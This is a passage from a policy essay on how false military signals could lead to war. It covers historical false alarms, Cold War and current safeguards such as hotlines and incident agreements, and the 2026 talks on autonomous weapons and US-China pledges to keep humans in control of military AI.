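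The process Bracken feared may have begun in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer. Soviet forces prepared some of their aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, an American general responsible for air force intelligence in Europe, saw signs of this but decided not to recommend raising the alert level in response. A presidential advisory board that reviewed the episode in 1990 called such choices "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because the officers had not realised how frightened the Soviet side might be. Historians still disagree about how frightened it was. If the danger was real, Perroots's decision stopped the two sides from continuing to raise their alert levels in response to each other.

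### A missile in a Polish village

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility at Przewodów in eastern Poland and killed two men. The Associated Press, relying on one unnamed American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into a NATO country. News outlets around the world repeated the report, which made one official's mistake look widely confirmed. Poland's government called the missile Russian-made, which was true but misleading, because Ukraine also used Russian-made missiles. Ukraine's president called the strike a Russian attack on NATO.

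By the next morning President Biden had told reporters that the missile's trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. Poland and NATO then said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had missed its target. The Associated Press withdrew its story.

The missile strike at Przewodów is a good argument for dense networks. NATO's radars and aircraft had been watching the area and recorded the missile's path, so leaders had evidence that was independent of the press and the two governments at war. They also had hours to use it, because no weapons were set to fire back automatically and no second missile was heading for Poland. Polish leaders raised the readiness of some units and waited for the radar data.

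### The case against accidental war

Sceptics of accidental war can cite all these episodes as evidence. The historian Michael Howard wrote that he had yet to find an accidental war. Marc Trachtenberg has made the most careful case, about 1914 in *History and Strategy* (1991) and later about accidental war in general. He argues that the leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg understood that general mobilisation would mean war and chose it, and he rejects the popular story that railway timetables and mobilisation plans dragged Europe into the First World War.

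A sceptic can also argue that fear of losing control makes leaders more careful. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both seen things go wrong in October 1962, and they hurried to settle. A government with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can still retaliate after a first strike, so it need not act on a warning it doubts. The false alarms had very different causes (a training tape, a faulty chip, sunlight on clouds, a research rocket), yet people caught every one, usually well below the level of a president. Luck is unlikely to explain every case.

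This argument probably refutes the idea that a machine's error could start a nuclear war out of nowhere. It is weaker against the idea that a false signal could mislead leaders into choosing war, and the Gulf of Tonkin incident comes close to an example. On the night of 4 August 1964, two days after a real clash with North Vietnamese boats, the American destroyers *Maddox* and *Turner Joy* reported that they were under torpedo attack. Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, soon cabled that "freak weather effects" on radar and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. But officials in Washington had intercepted North Vietnamese messages that seemed to confirm the attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes the same day, and within three days Congress passed the resolution he later used to expand the war.

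Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, concluded in a study released in 2005 that there had been no attack on 4 August. He found that the agency's analysts had misread the intercepts, which were largely about the aftermath of the earlier clash. The two kinds of evidence seemed to agree because people expected an attack when they interpreted both. The case is still consistent with Trachtenberg's view, since Johnson authorised the strikes and might well have escalated in Vietnam anyway, but the false report gave him a reason to act and the votes in Congress. There was also time to reconsider, because doubts about the report arrived hours before the bombs fell.

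### What a record of zero can show

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so two hostile nuclear powers have coexisted for about 77 years without a false alarm leading to nuclear war.

| Chance per year | Chance of 77 years without a war | Chance of a war in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 5% | 2% | 92% |

The clean record nearly rules out a risk of 5 percent a year, which some people talked about during the Cold War as if it were realistic. It favours a risk of 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only about two to one, because a world with the higher risk would still have had close to an even chance of getting this far without a war. Yet the two figures imply very different dangers over the next half-century. The record is also somewhat less reassuring than it looks, because few historians would be left to examine it if there had been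 a war.

We learn more from how checks caught the near misses than from the fact that none led to war. Someone had a second source that the error had not reached and enough time to consult it, but both conditions could change.

Suppose crews resolve half of the remaining false alarms every two minutes. After eight minutes, roughly the time Russia's radar crews took in 1995, about 6 alarms in 100 would still be unresolved. With the same crews and equipment, about 84 in 100 would still be unresolved after 30 seconds, the shorter of the times Pakistan's Rana Sanaullah gave for judging the missile heading for Nur Khan.

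Faster networks also speed up the checks. If crews could resolve half of the remaining alarms every 15 seconds, only 25 in 100 would be unresolved after 30 seconds. The outcome depends on whether checking speeds up as much as the weapons do, and rechecking a spoofed or jammed sensor may take as long as before.

Stopping a false alarm also requires a separate source of data. In 1979 officers telephoned stations whose data had not passed through the faulty computer. If the same software now fuses the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, a call to another headquarters may reach someone looking at the same mistake. That mistake could come from an attack on a processing centre, as Schneider warns, or from a simple fault, as Sagan warns. An armed force can keep a separate source by letting some officers see raw data from at least one sensor, though they would need to practise reading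 it.

### Brakes that exist, and what they cost

Each of the available safeguards acts at a different point on the way from a wrong report to a war.

| Brake | What it would interrupt | Main cost | Verification problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by a separate sensor before an irreversible act | One error passing for several reports | Delay, and paralysis if the enemy destroys the second sensor | Opponents cannot see each other's launch procedures |
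| Limits on automated fire | Machines answering machines | A defender who must wait while under attack | A programmer can change the limit in minutes |
| Hotlines | A local event looking like a strategic attack | Little money, but an enemy could use the line to deceive | Nobody can check a message in time |
| Incident agreements | Close encounters that produce wrong reports | Less freedom to shadow and intimidate | Breaches are visible, intentions are not |
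| Rules for uncrewed systems | Surprising moves by machines | Opponents learn how the machines will behave | A remotely controlled boat looks like an autonomous one |
| Pledges of human control | A launch on a machine's word alone | Slower responses | A person may be present and approve everything |

The United States tries to confirm a missile attack with two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and ground radars, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Data-fusion methods such as covariance intersection can stop a copied report from adding confidence, but they can't replace a second sensor. Requiring a second sensor is easiest when the response can wait. A ship under attack by a sea-skimming missile may have only one radar and less than a minute to respond, so it would be unreasonable to forbid its crew to shoot at the missile. Firing at the launcher, or at anything on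 the enemy's territory, can usually wait for confirmation from another sensor.

The same line is a good place to limit automation. A government could let software shoot down incoming missiles but require an officer's approval before anything hits the other side. But if approval takes a minute and the enemy's launcher can fire every 20 seconds, the launcher gets three more shots. Unlike a stock market's circuit breaker, this limit doesn't require anyone else's consent.

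Proving to an opponent that such a limit exists is much harder. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial answer in 2013. Each side would keep a sealed record of every engagement, including the sensor data and the operator's command. It would give an international agency only a hash, a short code computed from the record that would no longer match if anyone altered it. Inspectors could later ask to see the record of a suspicious attack and check it against the code. This would protect military secrets fairly well, but it could only show afterwards that a person gave an order, and a state could leave an engagement out of its records.

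### Hotlines and rules for encounters

Washington and Moscow set up the first hotline, a teletype link, in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty* during the Six-Day War. American carrier aircraft flew towards the ship, and President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership why before Moscow could mistake the aircraft for an attack on Egypt.

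In a 1971 agreement, the two governments went further. They promised to notify each other at once of accidental or unexplained nuclear incidents, and of unidentified objects or signs of interference detected by their warning systems, where these could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement directly addresses the problem of false signals, but to comply, a government would have to admit, when the danger is greatest, that it may be unable to detect an attack.

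The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years in which their ships had shadowed and sometimes bumped each other. The agreement forbids simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and sets out signals that crews can use to announce what they are about to do. Officers from the two navies met privately every year to review complaints. The agreement's great advantage is that a captain can see whether the other ship is obeying it. Some harassment continued, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Nobody fired, because both navies recognized this as harassment rather than an attack.

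The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities bears more directly on networked forces because it covers interference with command and control networks that could cause harm, and lets either side ask the other to stop. It also covers troops or aircraft that stray across a border, dangerous use of lasers, and activity in special caution areas. However, jamming is hard to attribute, and both sides now treat it as an ordinary part of war. The agreement was written for peacetime, so it would be most useful early in a crisis, before fighting starts.

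These arrangements work only if people use them. In 1995 the notice was in the wrong office in Moscow. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint centre for sharing warning data but never opened it. The centre might have cleared up such a mistake in minutes. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Samaa TV's *US, China to restore military hotlines after Trump-Xi summit* cites a CSIS count of more than 90 communication links between the two countries that went dormant during Trump's first term.

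In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed extending the idea to machines through an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. States might agree on how uncrewed vessels signal, how close they may come to other ships and what they will do if someone interferes with them. If a crew knew that a drone boat always turns away at 500 metres, they could tell that a boat that kept coming was not behaving normally. An enemy could use the same knowledge to herd the boats or get close to them safely, so navies would probably disclose only the simplest rules, which may be enough to prevent the most common misunderstandings.

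### What the Geneva talks produced

UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of governmental experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only then whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

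*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning the draft text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words, and by half past three the delegates had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and dropped the prohibitions. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls the result a veto for Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Three days later, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control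 (ICRC, 2026).

The kind of treaty most states want would only partly address escalation, because its main purpose is to protect people under the laws of war. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the UN and the Red Cross want to ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict. A ban on weapons that target people would still allow drones to attack radars and ships. The ban on unpredictable weapons could matter a great deal, since nobody can test in advance how one side's software will react to the other's. Taken literally, it might cover almost any weapon that can strike an opponent's automated forces without approval, which helps to explain why military powers resist it.

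The working draft discussed in March was weaker and called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted in Al-Monitor (2026). Such a rule could interrupt an automated exchange if "appropriate" meant approval for each strike on enemy territory, but states could interpret the word differently. Inspectors would also face the problem that Gubrud and Altmann tried to solve, and any member can block a verification scheme.

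### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made the best-known promise between the two largest military powers. The White House said they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The promise would keep a person between a false warning and a nuclear launch, but the two governments gave up little by making it, because neither has shown any wish to hand over that decision. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that it was never a formal agreement. It also doesn't cover the software that produces the warning, which is where a false signal would take effect.

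In May 2026 the leaders of China and the United States agreed to launch a dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese side called it AI. Neither passage defines an incident, so the channel might cover a stray drone, or only cases such as a chatbot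 helping a criminal.

If an AI system on one side did damage that nobody had ordered, a quick message might keep the other side from taking it for an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before a crisis. The US and Soviet navies' yearly meetings under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement suggest they are right, since people are more likely to believe someone they have dealt with before.

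The military memorandum matters more for false signals, but it has moved slowly. In September Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two sides would sign it "as soon as possible". Their officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and agreed that practical communication measures were important, according to the Pentagon's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November the Russian magazine *Profil* relayed a South China Morning Post report attributing the delay to disagreements within the American administration. Neither government appears to have announced a signing since.

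On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than the 2024 promise. It would cover the air defences, drones and targeting software where a false signal is most likely to start. But it rests on one official's summary, and "involved" is a weak requirement. People were involved at every step when the USS Gettysburg fired on its own side's jets. American policy doesn't require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon would have to rewrite its directive to keep the promise in a strict sense. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) reports that the month's other summit statement, from Trump, Xi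 and Vladimir Putin, contained general language on nuclear risks and no steps to carry it out.

Both governments also declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other states signed at a summit in Spain in February 2026, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026).

India and Pakistan, whose conflict in May 2025 prompted Afzal's warning, have older safeguards. Their armies have a hotline, and every January the two governments exchange lists of nuclear facilities that they have promised not to attack. A 2005 agreement also requires them to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, but it does not cover drones or cruise missiles, such as the BrahMos that landed near Mian Channu.
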